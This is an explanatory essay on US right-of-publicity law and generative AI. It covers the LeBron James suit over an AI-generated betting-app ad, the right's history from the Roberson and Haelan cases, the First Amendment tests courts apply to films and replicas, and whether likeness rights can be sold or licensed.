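# The right of publicity and generative AI: who controls a person's likeness

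## What does the right of publicity protect, and against whom?

The right of publicity is a right under American state law to stop others from using one's name, face, voice or other marks of identity without permission. It grew out of privacy law in the early twentieth century, when courts first had to decide whether a company could print a stranger's portrait on its advertising. Some states still call it a privacy claim, or the tort of appropriation (a tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation). Congress has never enacted a general federal version, so the right's scope varies by state, and the First Amendment's free-speech protections limit it everywhere. For most of the right's history, a convincing imitation of a person required an impersonator or a visual-effects studio. Generative AI, software that produces new images, video and speech on request, can now make one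 for almost no money.

On 17 November 2026 the basketball player LeBron James sued PlayVision, a California startup whose betting-research app shares his nickname, Bron. According to Inquisitr's *LeBron James sues Bron over 'willful, bad-faith tactic' using his AI likeness* (2026), the complaint describes an ad in which an AI-generated figure with James's tattoos, voice and No. 23 jersey sits in a locker room and scrolls through the app. EconoTimes' *LeBron James Sues PlayVision Over AI Ad Allegedly Using His Likeness* (2026) reports that the video drew about a million views on X within a day. James's lawyers sent a cease-and-desist letter on 5 November, and PlayVision took the ad off its own X and Instagram accounts, but copies that others had reposted stayed up. James wants a court order against further use of his name, the money PlayVision made from it, and damages that include the market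 value of the use. These were allegations when he filed, and PlayVision had not said whether it would contest the suit.

An advertisement like this one involves five kinds of party. James is a subject, a real person whose face and voice appear. So is his former teammate Luka Dončić, who was also in the ad and sent his own letter. The creator is whoever made the clip, here PlayVision or someone working for it. PlayVision is also the publisher, because it chose to release the clip; in other cases the publisher is a newspaper, film studio or record label that played no part in making the work. X and Instagram are hosts, which carry what their users upload. The developer is the company that built the video model used to generate the figure. James sued PlayVision and its two founders, but not the hosts or the developer. Courts have applied publicity law to defendants like PlayVision for a century,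 but rarely to developers.

### From a flour poster to a tradeable right

The first important case also concerned an advertisement. A flour company printed the portrait of Abigail Roberson, a teenager, on about 25,000 posters without asking her. She sued, and the lawyers Rosenthal and Werbin quote her complaint that she "suffered a severe nervous shock" and took to her bed. In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against her, four to three. The majority found no precedent for a right of privacy and feared the lawsuits that would follow if it created one. The public reaction was so hostile that the state legislature acted within a year. The statute of 1903, now sections 50 and 51 of the Civil Rights Law, made it a crime and a civil wrong to use a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent.

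Georgia recognized a similar right through its courts. In *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance* (1905), an insurer had run an artist's photograph in a newspaper with a testimonial he never gave, and the state's supreme court held that he could sue under the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case. As the law professor Rothman (2026) points out in *Reframing Deepfakes*, the court treated control over one's own likeness as a matter of both liberty and property. Most states later protected likeness through a statute or the common law, and some used both, so a claim can rest on a short statute in one state and on judicial opinions in another.

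Neither route did much for a business that had paid to use a famous person's picture. If a baseball player had only a right to be left alone, his contract with a chewing-gum company gave the company just a promise not to sue. The company had no right of its own to enforce against a rival that printed his picture on its cards. A federal appeals court changed that in *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum* (1953). It held that a player has a separate interest in the publicity value of his photograph and can grant an exclusive privilege to use it, which the buyer can defend against outsiders. The court called this a "right of publicity".

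Crowell & Moring's law firm alert *AI and the Right of Publicity* (2023) treats *Haelan* as the point at which New York came to see the right as mainly economic. But *Haelan* was a federal court's reading of New York law, and New York today recognizes no common-law right apart from its statute, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *New York Right of Publicity Law*. Rothman holds that the right protected personal and commercial interests, and both the famous and the obscure, from its beginnings in the early 1900s. The disagreement matters in practice because a right meant to protect a personality is harder to sell or leave to heirs than one meant to protect an asset.

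### What a plaintiff has to prove

California's common-law test states the claim concisely. It comes from *Eastwood v. Superior Court* (1983), in which Clint Eastwood sued the *National Enquirer* over a story about his love life. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant used the plaintiff's identity, that the use was to the defendant's advantage, "commercially or otherwise", that the plaintiff did not consent, and that injury resulted. James's complaint would easily fit this test. The figure in the locker room depicts him, PlayVision hoped to sell subscriptions, and he says he never agreed. As for injury, he says that his endorsement commands tens of millions of dollars and that he already has an exclusive agreement with Polymarket, a prediction market.

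None of the four elements concerns deception, so a caption reading "AI-generated" would not by itself defeat the claim, though it might reduce the injury. The elements don't require the person to be famous. They also don't depend on the technology used, so the same test applies to a deepfake and an oil painting.

California also has a narrower statute, Civil Code section 3344. Under the text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3344*, the defendant must have knowingly used the person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products or to advertise or sell something. A use does not fall under the section merely because a sponsor paid for the programme around it; a court must consider how directly the likeness was connected with the sponsorship. Newspapers, broadcasters, billboard owners and other advertising media are not liable unless they knew that the use was unauthorized. The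 statute gives plaintiffs stronger remedies, with a minimum award, the defendant's profits, possible punitive damages and legal fees. A defendant ordered to take the material down has two business days to do so, unless the order sets another time.

New York's statute is arranged differently, with separate criminal and civil sections. Section 50, in the New York State Senate's *Right of privacy*, makes the unauthorized use a misdemeanor. Section 51, in the New York State Senate's *Action for injunction and for damages*, lets the person sue for an injunction and damages if the use took place in the state "for advertising purposes or for the purposes of trade". Consent must be in writing. Knowledge matters less than under California's statute. A New York plaintiff can stop an innocent user and recover for the injury, and needs to show a knowing violation only to ask the jury for exemplary damages,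 which punish the defendant.

These tests may give different results when nobody is selling anything. Suppose a pupil makes a realistic video of a teacher ranting in class and posts it for laughs. There is no product or advertisement, so section 3344 does not apply, and Rothman doubts that New York's sections cover noncommercial deepfakes either. The teacher has an argument under California's common law, because the pupil's advantage need not be commercial. A court would have to decide whether attention from classmates is enough of an advantage, and the pupil could respond that the clip was satire, which raises the free-speech limits on the right.

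### Identity beyond the photograph

The portrait in Roberson's case was plainly of her. Courts have had more trouble with defendants who deliberately avoid using a person's actual image or voice, and three cases from the federal appeals court that covers California set the pattern.

In 1985 the singer Bette Midler declined to perform in a commercial for Ford. Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible. Section 3344 did not cover the imitation, because the voice on the tape belonged to someone else and the court took "likeness" to mean a visual image. Midler won the appeal anyway, under the common law. The court held in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988) that a company takes something that does not belong to it when it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product.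 Tom Waits, who refused on principle to do commercials, relied on the same rule against Frito-Lay after it advertised corn chips with an imitation of his gravelly singing. In 1992 the court upheld most of a jury award of about $2.5 million.

*White v. Samsung* (1992) went further. Samsung had run an advertisement showing a robot in a blond wig, an evening gown and jewellery, standing beside a game board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*. The robot clearly referred to Vanna White, the show's hostess, though nobody could mistake it for her. The court held that the robot was not her "likeness" under section 3344 but that a jury could still find that Samsung had appropriated her identity under the common law. Whether a robot counts as a likeness under the statute seems to depend on how detailed it is. The Digital Media Law Project's *California Right of Publicity Law* contrasts simpler robots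 like Samsung's, which may fall short of a likeness, with those in *Wendt v. Host International* (1997), which were modelled on two actors from the sitcom *Cheers*.

Judge Alex Kozinski thought *White* a serious mistake. When the full court declined to rehear the case, he wrote in dissent that the ruling gave celebrities control over anything that brings them to mind, leaving less for parodists, advertisers and everybody else to work with. His objection has force because Vanna White's role on the programme consisted largely of a costume and a place to stand, and a right in those is close to a right in an idea. Against that, Samsung chose the wig and the board because they brought her in particular to mind, and it paid her nothing.

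Most generated video poses an easier question, because the output looks and sounds like the person. PlayVision's figure had James's face and build, and the jersey and nickname only confirmed his identity. Voice cloning is harder to classify. Midler lost under the statute because the recording used an imitator's voice, not hers. A clone is also new sound, but software derives it from recordings of the person it copies. New York's statute has protected voice since 1995, according to the *New York* page of Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity, an online guide to state law. In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), two voice actors said that a text-to-speech company had paid them for recordings it described as for research only, then sold clones of their voices. A federal court let their claims under sections 50 and 51 proceed. Rothman counts the ruling among the first to apply the New York statute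 to cloned voices. Neither actor needed the kind of fame that Midler's claim depended on.

### Copyright, trademark, defamation and false light

A person who finds a fake of themselves online may have several other claims, and they are easy to confuse with this one.

Copyright protects original works recorded in some form, and an owner who sues must show that the defendant copied protected material. The photographer normally owns the copyright in a photograph, but no one owns the face it shows. James could not sue for copyright infringement over a broadcast clip of himself unless he held the rights to the clip. If a model produces a new image that does not closely copy any particular photograph, the photographer may have no claim either. People who take selfies are better off because they are also the photographers. Copyright can also work against the subject. In *Laws v. Sony Music* (2006),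 a singer objected when her label licensed her old recording for use in a new song, and the court held that federal copyright law preempted, or displaced, her state publicity claim. By contrast, Midler could sue over an imitation of her voice even though Ford's agency had a licence to use the song.

Trademark law and the related law of unfair competition protect the signs buyers use to identify who is behind a product. The plaintiff generally has to show that consumers are likely to be confused about source, sponsorship or endorsement, and usually has to have a trade connected with their name. These laws suit a star shown in a fake advertisement but offer little to a schoolteacher, who has no brand. Fakes have shown Tom Hanks promoting a dental plan and Taylor Swift promoting cookware, and James pleaded trademark violations alongside his publicity claim, as CBS News' *LeBron James sues makers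 of AI sports-betting app* (2026) reports.

Defamation requires a false statement of fact, communicated to someone else, that harms the plaintiff's reputation, and the defendant must be at fault. A public figure has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. False light is a privacy tort for publicity that gives a false and highly offensive impression of someone, even if it does not harm their reputation. Some states, including New York, do not recognize it. PlayVision's ad has a defamatory element, since it showed an active player browsing bets on NBA players, which league rules forbid. But James does not need to prove that anyone believed the ad to win a publicity claim. If PlayVision had used a genuine photograph of him holding his real phone, and written nothing untrue beside it, a defamation claim would have failed, but a publicity claim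 could still have succeeded.

### A right for everyone that few can afford to use

Sources differ on how many states recognize the right. In 2023 Crowell & Moring counted about thirty-eight, twenty-five of them with statutes. Rothman finds that almost every state allows a claim under statute or common law, and that none has rejected one for living people. Part of the gap probably exists because Rothman counts the appropriation tort as the same right under an older name. According to her, the large majority of states also let ordinary people sue, and the requirement that an identity have commercial value remains mainly in laws about the dead.

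The California legislature passed section 3344 in 1971 as a privacy measure, so that someone whose face had no market price could recover a fixed sum and legal fees. The sum is now $750, or the actual damages if they are higher. A lawyer who charges several hundred dollars an hour would charge more than $750 just to draft the complaint. The plaintiff can also claim the defendant's profits and has to prove only the gross revenue that the use brought in, but an unknown person's face in one advertisement rarely brings in much traceable revenue. The section awards legal fees to whichever side wins, so a plaintiff of modest means who loses may have to pay the advertiser's fees too.

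Alabama sets its statutory award at $5,000. New York's section 51 has no minimum, so a plaintiff there has to prove the dollar value of the injury or persuade a jury to award punitive damages for a knowing violation. James can use the price of his endorsements as evidence, but someone who has never sold an endorsement has to estimate how much money would compensate for the embarrassment.

People who are neither celebrities nor unknown do sue. Law360's *Influencer Says Underwear Co. Posted Lewd Deepfake* describes a lifestyle content creator who had agreed to be a brand ambassador for the underwear company EBY. She alleges that the company then used AI to make a replica of her and posted a video in which it appeared partly nude. Her contract and her trade in her own image give a court a basis for calculating damages. A California law signed in October 2025 raised the statutory damages for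 maliciously circulating intimate images without consent, including deepfakes, to as much as $250,000. A person whose face appears, fully clothed, in an advertisement for a product they have never heard of still starts from $750.

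## When may a creator depict a real person without permission?

PlayVision's clip of LeBron James was an advertisement, and people have more control over advertisements that depict them than over most other depictions. James would have a much weaker case against a film-maker who put the same generated figure into a drama about a gambling basketball star, because the First Amendment binds the states as well as Congress and overrides state publicity law where the two conflict. Courts have at least five ways of deciding when it overrides publicity law. Using a generated likeness good enough to stand in for an actor could be protected under one of them but not under another.

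### Advertisements, films and the exemptions

The Supreme Court has defined commercial speech as speech that "does no more than propose a commercial transaction", such as a jingle for corn chips. A state may ban misleading commercial speech, and it may restrict truthful commercial speech if the restriction directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Expressive works such as films, novels, songs and news reports have full protection. A state that wants to restrict them because of their content normally has to show that its rule is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. Few laws survive this standard, which is called strict scrutiny.

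An expressive work sold for profit is still not commercial speech. In 1952 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that films fall outside the First Amendment because studios make them for money. A studio can therefore sell tickets to a film about James's life without his permission, but a bakery needs his permission to print his face on a leaflet advertising its bread, even if the leaflet is free. Merchandise such as mugs and T-shirts falls between the two, and courts have treated it inconsistently.

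Many legislatures have exempted expressive works from their publicity statutes. In Columbia Law School's *Deepfakes* (2026), a symposium issue of a law journal, Ben Sheffner of the Motion Picture Association, the Hollywood studios' trade body, cites exemptions in Ohio, Arkansas, Louisiana, New York and California. California's exemption, in its section on dead personalities, covers plays, books, newspapers, musical compositions, television programmes and other audiovisual works, single original works of art, and advertisements for any of these, so it protects a film's trailer as well as the film. Several states have since narrowed such exemptions for digital replicas, and Bigman points out in *Publicity Rights Are Expanding in the Shadow of the First Amendment* that courts will have to decide how far the Constitution allows this.

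Exemptions are useful because they can end a lawsuit early. If a statute's list of exempt works includes television films, a judge can dismiss a case against someone who made one. Without a list, the defendant has to raise the First Amendment as a defence and pay lawyers to argue it. Neither California's section 3344, which covers the living, nor the state's common-law claim has a general exemption for films or novels. Sheffner observes that people unhappy with their portrayal usually sue under laws like these.

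### Fifteen seconds on the eleven o'clock news

The U.S. Supreme Court has ruled directly on how the right of publicity fits with the First Amendment only once, in *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting Co.* (1977). In 1972, Hugo Zacchini was performing as a human cannonball at a county fair in Burton, Ohio, where visitors paid no separate fee to watch him. He asked a freelance reporter for a television station not to film the act. The reporter complied that day, but the station's producer sent him back the next day, and he recorded the whole flight. The station showed the clip, about 15 seconds long, on its eleven o'clock news, with friendly commentary that urged viewers to see the act in person. Zacchini sued for $25,000 in damages.

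Ohio's supreme court agreed that he had a right to the publicity value of his performance, but ruled for the station because it thought the First Amendment let the press report matters of public interest even when a report took something a performer owned. The US Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four.

Justice Byron White, writing for the majority, distinguished this claim from a false-light claim. Someone whom a magazine has portrayed falsely wants less publicity, and the law can help only by keeping material from the public. Zacchini was happy for people to see his act, and the dispute was over who would publish it and who would collect the money. White reasoned that broadcasting the whole act threatened Zacchini's income because people who had watched it free at home would be less willing to pay to see it at a fair. He compared the claim to copyright. The First Amendment does not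 excuse a station that films and broadcasts somebody's play, and a state may likewise protect a performer's act to encourage people to invest in creating such things. Zacchini was asking for payment and had not tried to stop the broadcast, so the public would lose nothing if he won.

Justice Lewis Powell, writing for three of the four dissenters, doubted that "entire act" was a clear enough standard to decide even this case. The cannon shot had probably followed several minutes of introductions and ominous commentary that the station did not broadcast. Powell would have first asked how the station used the film, and would have protected any routine news use unless the report was a cover for commercial exploitation. He feared that editors unsure about a clip would leave it out. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented separately because he read the Ohio ruling as a decision about the limits of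 a state tort.

The majority left most questions open. White wrote that a report on Zacchini's appearance at the fair, with or without his picture, would be "a very different case". He described the claim as much narrower than a general complaint about the use of someone's name or likeness, and he declined to say where the line between protected and unprotected reports should fall. The Court also did not decide whether a performer can object to an imitation because, as White noted in a footnote, nobody had claimed that Zacchini's right would prevent the station from staging its own human cannonball act.

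Lower courts nevertheless cited *Zacchini* for much more than it decided, including the claim that the First Amendment does not protect anyone who appropriates a name or likeness for commercial purposes. Post and Rothman (2020), in *The First Amendment and the Right(s) of Publicity*, count nine states with a publicity or appropriation statute in 1977 and twenty-five by 2020. In a rough search, they found about 18 published publicity decisions from the 1970s and 112 from the 2010s. Most of those cases involved a face or a name, and nobody can take a person's "entire" face the way the station took an entire act, so courts had to work out other tests.

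### Why the transformative use test penalizes realism

A hypothetical film helps show how these tests differ. Suppose a studio releases a courtroom drama in which the judge has the face, body and voice of a famous living actor. A generative model produced every shot of the judge, and the actor never auditioned or signed anything. The judge is a fictional character, and nothing in the story is about the actor's life.

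Both the studio and the actor can rely on *Zacchini*. The studio will argue that it staged its own performance and took none of hers, a situation the footnote left undecided. The actor will rely on the reasoning about livelihood, because a studio that can generate her has no need to hire her. Curren's *Digital Replicas*, a student note published during the 2023 actors' strike, sides with the actor, arguing that the decision supports extending the right to films. The decision does not settle the dispute, because the station had broadcast a flight that Zacchini really made.

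California's supreme court adopted the transformative use test in *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001). Saderup, an artist, had drawn a realistic portrait of the Three Stooges and sold it as lithographs and on T-shirts without permission from the company that owned the dead comedians' rights. The test borrows from fair use, the copyright doctrine that excuses some copying, and protects a depiction if the artist has added enough creative material to make it "something more than a mere celebrity likeness or imitation". One way to decide is to ask whether the likeness is raw material for a new work or the whole substance of it. Saderup was clearly skilled, but the court ruled against him because he had used his skill to produce a conventional likeness.

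In *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003), the same court held that the First Amendment protected a comic book from a suit by the rock musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter. The comic's two villains, the Autumn brothers, had the Winters' long white hair but were half human and half worm, and the court found that DC had transformed the musicians' likenesses.

Federal courts then applied the test to video games and made it stricter. In *Hart v. Electronic Arts* (2013), a former Rutgers University quarterback sued over a college football game in which an unnamed player had his number, height, weight and build. The appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states ruled for him. It reasoned that the digital Hart played college football in a stadium, as the real one had, and that users' ability to edit the figure did not change that. Later that year the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California,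 reached the same result on the same series of games in the litigation over student athletes' likenesses known as the NCAA case. Dissenting judges in both cases objected that the majority had looked only at the athlete's figure and ignored the large amount of original work in the rest of the game.

The studio behind the courtroom drama could win or lose depending on which of these approaches a judge takes. A judge who considers the whole work would see a script, a plot and other characters, with the actor's face as one ingredient, while a judge who considers only the figure would see an unaltered face and voice. The actor also appears to be doing her job, much as the quarterbacks did. The studio could answer that the athletes were playing themselves, whereas she is playing a fictional character. That difference is real, but it may not be enough for a court that looks for changes to the likeness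 itself.

The studio wants the generated judge because audiences will accept her as the actor, but the more convincing the replica is, the weaker the studio's defence. The studio could improve its legal position by giving her a cartoon face or a worm's body, but then it would have no reason to use her.

The rule is sensible for merchandise, because a realistic portrait on a T-shirt competes with the licensed T-shirt, and a realistic avatar competes with the athlete's own deal with a game company. Realism is therefore a rough guide to whether a copy will replace something the subject could have sold. Realism is a poor guide for other works. Post and Rothman note that if art had to transform its subject, almost no photography would qualify for protection. A New York court made the same point in *Nussenzweig v. diCorcia* (2006), when it protected a photographer who had photographed a stranger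 in the street and offered prints for $20,000 to $30,000. The rule also makes a grotesque caricature legally safer than an accurate portrait, though the subject may mind the caricature far more.

Judges have also applied the test inconsistently. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, relied partly on it to protect prints of a realistic painting of Tiger Woods winning the Masters. Post and Rothman find that decision hard to reconcile with the Three Stooges ruling. Hallmark put Paris Hilton's head on a cartoon waitress's body for a birthday card, and the Ninth Circuit refused to hold the card transformative as a matter of law.

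### Motive, relevance and strict scrutiny

Missouri's supreme court rejected the transformative approach in *Doe v. TCI Cablevision* (2003). Tony Twist, a hockey player with a reputation for fighting, sued over a Mafia boss called Tony Twistelli in the comic book *Spawn*. The court asked whether the publisher had used the name mainly to make an expressive comment or mainly to exploit its commercial value, and decided that the name was "predominantly a ploy to sell comic books". A jury later awarded Twist $15 million. *Winter*, decided the same year on similar facts, had the opposite outcome.

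A famous actor would probably do well under this predominant use test. The drama makes no comment on her, and the studio presumably chose her face because it sells tickets. But studios choose human stars for the same reason, and few people would say this makes a film less expressive. The judges in *Hart* called the test "subjective at best, arbitrary at worst". In 2007 a federal appeals court, also applying Missouri law, used a looser balancing approach. It let a fantasy-baseball company use players' names and statistics, partly because this did not much reduce the players' incentive to play. A replica that took an actor's roles would be harder to defend under that approach.

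Creators do better under the relatedness test, which comes from *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989). Ginger Rogers had sued over the title of Federico Fellini's film *Ginger and Fred*, about two Italian dancers known for imitating her and Fred Astaire. The court held that a creator may use a real person's name unless the work is "wholly unrelated" to that person or the use is a disguised advertisement for something else. Some courts also allow a claim when the creator uses the name only to attract attention. New York and Kentucky courts and several federal appeals courts have used versions of this test. But when Rosa Parks sued over a song titled with her name, the Sixth Circuit thought a jury could find that the song had nothing to do with her.

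The studio would probably win under *Rogers*, since the actor's face is on screen for much of the film and is hard to call irrelevant to it. Her lawyers would argue that the story is not about her, while Fellini's was about people who imitated Ginger Rogers. The *Rogers* test was designed for titles, so it does not settle which argument is right.

*Sarver v. Chartier* (2016) took the approach that most protects creators. Jeffrey Sarver, an army bomb-disposal expert, said that the main character of *The Hurt Locker* was based on him. The Ninth Circuit held that California's right of publicity restricted speech based on its content, applied strict scrutiny and ruled for the film-makers. To reconcile this with its different treatment of the college athletes three years earlier, the court limited the new rule to plaintiffs who had not already built a marketable identity.

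If the studio had generated its judge from the face of an unknown actor who had never had a paying role, her claim might have faced strict scrutiny and failed. The star, whose identity already has market value, could have insisted on the transformative use test and perhaps won. This result is peculiar because the unknown actor may need the work more.

Because of these differences, a plaintiff's choice of court or claim can affect the outcome. The former football player Jim Brown sued Electronic Arts over his appearance in a football video game, and in 2013 the Ninth Circuit rejected his false-endorsement claim under a trademark version of the *Rogers* test. A California state court let his publicity claim over the game proceed, and that case ended in 2016 with a $600,000 judgment for him. By then, the Ninth Circuit had allowed other retired players to pursue publicity claims over the same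 game.

### Docudramas and the cost of winning

Film-makers who tell stories about real people usually win in the end. Christopher Porco, whom a New York jury had convicted of murdering his father and trying to murder his mother, sued the Lifetime channel in 2013 over a television film about the crime. A judge ordered Lifetime not to broadcast it, but an appeals court overturned that order. New York courts ordinarily don't apply the state's privacy statute to newsworthy subjects, but since 1913 they have made an exception for some invented accounts that pass as true. Porco alleged that the film was "materially and substantially fictitious", and in 2017 an appeals court let his claim go forward. In 2021, after eight years of litigation, an appeals court held that the First Amendment barred the claim.

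In *De Havilland v. FX Networks* (2018), Olivia de Havilland, then 100, sued over the miniseries *Feud*, in which Catherine Zeta-Jones played her. The trial judge refused to dismiss the case, concluding that the portrayal was not transformative because FX had tried to make it as realistic as possible. Under that reasoning, accuracy would have been a legal liability for every biographical drama in California. An appeals court reversed the decision nine months after de Havilland sued in June 2017, and her further appeals ended in January 2019.

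Neither case settles how a court would rule on the courtroom drama. Human actors played Porco and de Havilland in stories about them, and protecting such stories allows people to discuss public events and the people involved. The studio instead used a woman's likeness to generate an actor who plays a judge in a story about someone else. A court could protect docudramas very strongly and still rule for her, because a biographer has to depict their subject, whereas the studio could have cast someone else as the judge.

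### Four interests under one name

Post and Rothman think courts keep disagreeing because they look for a single test for several different rights. They separate four interests that a publicity claim may protect and argue that each needs its own answer under the First Amendment.

The first interest is in performance, and Zacchini's claim is an example. It protects a particular act as copyright protects a particular text. The First Amendment does little to limit such a claim, even against news programmes, if the law allows something like fair use for parody, criticism and scholarship. The interest also covers new performances made from recorded ones. In *No Doubt v. Activision* (2011), a rock band had let a games company scan its members and record their movements, and the company then used the avatars in ways the contract did not allow. On this view, a studio that digitally reworked Tom Cruise's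 performance in *Top Gun* to make a sequel without him could violate his right, but it could hire another actor to imitate him.

Generative models make that distinction hard to apply. A model may have learned the actor's face and manner from her films without copying any shot from them. She has a strong claim if that counts as deriving a new performance from her old ones, but otherwise a studio could avoid the claim by using a model instead of editing footage. Post and Rothman, who wrote before this kind of software was widely available, would impose liability only when the new performance is "truly derived" from an actual one.

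Commercial value is a different interest, because it attaches to an identity apart from any performance. Post and Rothman divide the harm into confusion about endorsement or participation, diminishment through overexposure or unpleasant associations, and unjust enrichment, meaning that someone has used a valuable identity without paying. They also sort speech into three kinds. Public discourse includes films, books, art and news. Commercial speech is mainly advertising. Commodities are goods such as mugs and pencil sharpeners, which courts tend to treat as having no First Amendment value. Their conclusions about commercial-value claims are these:

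| Harm | In public discourse | In commercial speech | On commodities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion | Allowed if explicit or serious | Allowed, with fair use exceptions | Allowed |
| Diminishment | Unconstitutional | Probably allowed, with fair use exceptions | Allowed |
| Unjust enrichment | Unconstitutional | Probably allowed, with fair use exceptions | Allowed |

The actor in the courtroom drama would therefore lose if she complained only that the studio had profited from her face without paying her. She could win if the studio had seriously misled people into thinking that she took part. A caption saying that software generated the judge could decide this case, although it would not defeat an ordinary claim under California's common law. A line in the closing credits might not be enough if people had already bought tickets because the trailer and posters led them to believe she had performed.

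The remaining interests are personal. A right of control would let people decide whether others may use their identity, even when the use doesn't cost them money. Post and Rothman warn that such a right could greatly restrict the circulation of information, and they compare it to Europe's "right to be forgotten", which lets people have some search results about themselves removed. They also argue against unjust-enrichment claims on the ground that the public may discuss names and faces already in public view. That argument seems at least as strong against applying a right of control to films.

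A dignity claim covers humiliation, like what Abigail Roberson felt when she saw her face on flour posters. Post and Rothman would require the plaintiff to show that the use was "highly offensive" to a reasonable person, as other privacy torts do. The First Amendment limits such claims, especially those by public figures. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a magazine's crude parody of a well-known preacher. But the supreme courts of Illinois and Vermont have upheld laws against distributing intimate images without consent. If the studio had generated a nude scene for its judge, the actor's dignity claim might be her strongest, and it would not depend on her fame.

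The scheme explains some results that otherwise look arbitrary. On this view, Zacchini won against a news programme and de Havilland lost against a television drama because only Zacchini had lost control of a performance. But a judge still has to decide which kind of speech is at issue, and Post and Rothman admit that no mechanical test can settle that. Georgia's supreme court found that plastic busts of Martin Luther King Jr. did not express an idea, while a federal court in Alabama protected a mass-produced plaque of Rosa Parks sold by Target.

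### Whether the right belongs in films at all

Sheffner proposes a simpler rule in which the right of publicity "has no place" in films, books, songs or journalism, and defamation and privacy law deal with false or degrading portrayals. He relies on *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), in which the Supreme Court said that laws restricting speech because of its content are presumptively unconstitutional. Publicity laws seem to fit that description because they apply only to speech that depicts a particular person. A federal appeals court took a similar view in 1994, when it quoted with approval the proposition that only the use of an identity in advertising infringes the right of publicity.

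Sheffner's employer represents studios that want to depict people without paying them, but Lifetime's eight years in court support his point about cost. A clear exemption protects a small documentary company that could not afford such a defence. Post and Rothman reply that *Reed*, taken literally, would eliminate most of the right, perhaps everything except claims about confusion. They doubt that courts will go that far with such a well-established tort.

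Sheffner concedes, though, that a court could find a compelling interest in stopping replicas that replace living actors or recording artists and so interfere with their ability to earn a living. This is close to the majority's reasoning in *Zacchini*. It is also the main argument Curren makes for actors, on the grounds that a replica takes no days off, needs no stunt double and gives the studio complete control of the performance. Sheffner does not extend the concession to the dead, who no longer earn a living.

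The concession is hard to limit to generative AI, because a human lookalike can also take work from a star, and Post and Rothman's performance right would not stop a studio from hiring one for a film. A court that ruled for an actor whose likeness was generated would have to explain why software is different. It could point out that the copy is exact, or that a studio can make as many copies as it likes, whereas a convincing human double is rare and has to be paid.

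## Can a person sell, license or bequeath their likeness?

The studio behind the courtroom drama could avoid all of these tests by getting permission, but it would have to find out whose. The actor may have sold the rights in her likeness years ago, or promised one company exclusive use of it. If she has died, the rights may belong to her children, or to an investment firm that bought them from her children. Permission from the wrong person would not protect the studio, and the person who does hold the rights might approve a replica of her against her wishes.

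An assignment transfers ownership of the right of publicity, so the buyer can approve or refuse uses of the likeness and sue over them. In principle, the buyer could sue an actor who sold the right for appearing in somebody else's advertisement. Under a licence, the person keeps ownership and permits certain uses on certain terms. An exclusive licence can come close to an assignment in practice, because the person agrees not to give anyone else the same permission. Any part of the right that survives the person's death passes under their will or, if they have none, under the state's inheritance rules.

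### Whether anyone should be able to buy a likeness

Tennessee's publicity statute makes a person's rights in their name, photograph, voice and likeness "freely assignable". A singer could therefore sell the rights to her voice for a fixed sum and have no say over how it is used afterwards. The legislature rewrote the statute in 2024, largely to deal with digital replicas, but the new version still allows such sales. Rothman notes that it also lets a company that has a contract with a recording artist enforce the artist's rights in voice and likeness.

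In a 1982 case about busts of Martin Luther King Jr., Georgia's supreme court gave the usual argument for letting people freely assign their publicity rights. Without assignment, it said, "full commercial exploitation of one's name and likeness is practically impossible". A record label that spends money on an unknown singer wants to be sure she cannot take the rights elsewhere once she is famous. The singer, in turn, may prefer cash now to royalties that may never come.

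Rothman has long argued the opposite, that the right should be inalienable, so that only the subject can own it. According to Mundy-Jackson's *How the Right of Publicity, Privacy, and Personhood Should Guide Judicial Skepticism*, Rothman's reasons are that a sale burdens fundamental rights, turns a person into a commodity and is economically inefficient. College athletes illustrate the last reason. If a student assigned his likeness to the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which runs American college sport, the association could stop him from endorsing anything, and perhaps from appearing in professional broadcasts later.

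Mundy-Jackson adds that courts do not treat the right as ordinary property. None has let creditors take it in a bankruptcy, although the estate of Ronald Goldman tried to get O. J. Simpson's. In divorces, courts have at most counted the future earnings that fame may bring. He also points to the market in college athletes' endorsements, worth up to $1 billion by 2023, which grew after the NCAA loosened its control over current players. That example is weaker than it looks because the NCAA had relied heavily on its rules against paying amateurs, which would have blocked endorsements regardless of who owned the likeness.

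*Haelan* is better evidence against the Georgia court, because the chewing-gum company could enforce its privilege against a rival without owning the ballplayer's identity. Similarly, buyers still pay for song copyrights even though an author can cancel a transfer during a period that begins 35 years after it. Paul McCartney and others have used that power, or the threat of it, to get new deals.

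The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that would create a federal right over digital replicas, largely matches Rothman's position. A living person could not assign the right, and a court could not transfer it to creditors. But the bill would still class the right as property, and a person could license all of it exclusively to one company. How much control she kept would depend on the rules for licences.

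### Permission the subject never knowingly gave

Rothman uses the term "deceptively-authorized" for deepfakes that are lawful on paper but that the subject never knowingly approved. The subject may have agreed to one recording and then found it reused for something else, as the voice actors in *Lehrman v. Lovo* alleged, or someone else may own or control the rights. She argues that these replicas injure the subject just as unauthorized ones do and also mislead the public, because viewers assume the person on screen agreed to appear.

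A person who has signed a release is in a weaker legal position than someone whose likeness was faked without any agreement, because the defendant can point to the release. Contestants on *America's Got Talent* have signed releases that, according to Mundy-Jackson, give up their publicity rights forever and in any medium, including ones not yet invented. A producer who wanted to generate a new performance by a 2023 contestant could cite such a release in its favour.

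Most people have agreed to similar terms without noticing. The terms of X and Instagram let those companies modify whatever users upload, and Instagram's also cover "derivative works", meaning new works based on existing ones. A court might well decide that permission to modify a holiday photograph, for example by cropping it, doesn't extend to animating the person in it so that they appear to talk. But the user would have to sue, and the company could cite the terms in its defence.

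Children have even less say, because a parent can consent for them. Brooke Shields's mother signed unlimited consents for photographs taken when Shields was ten. As a teenager, Shields tried to stop the photographer from using the pictures again. In 1983, before photographs could be used to generate new ones, New York's highest court held that the consents bound her.

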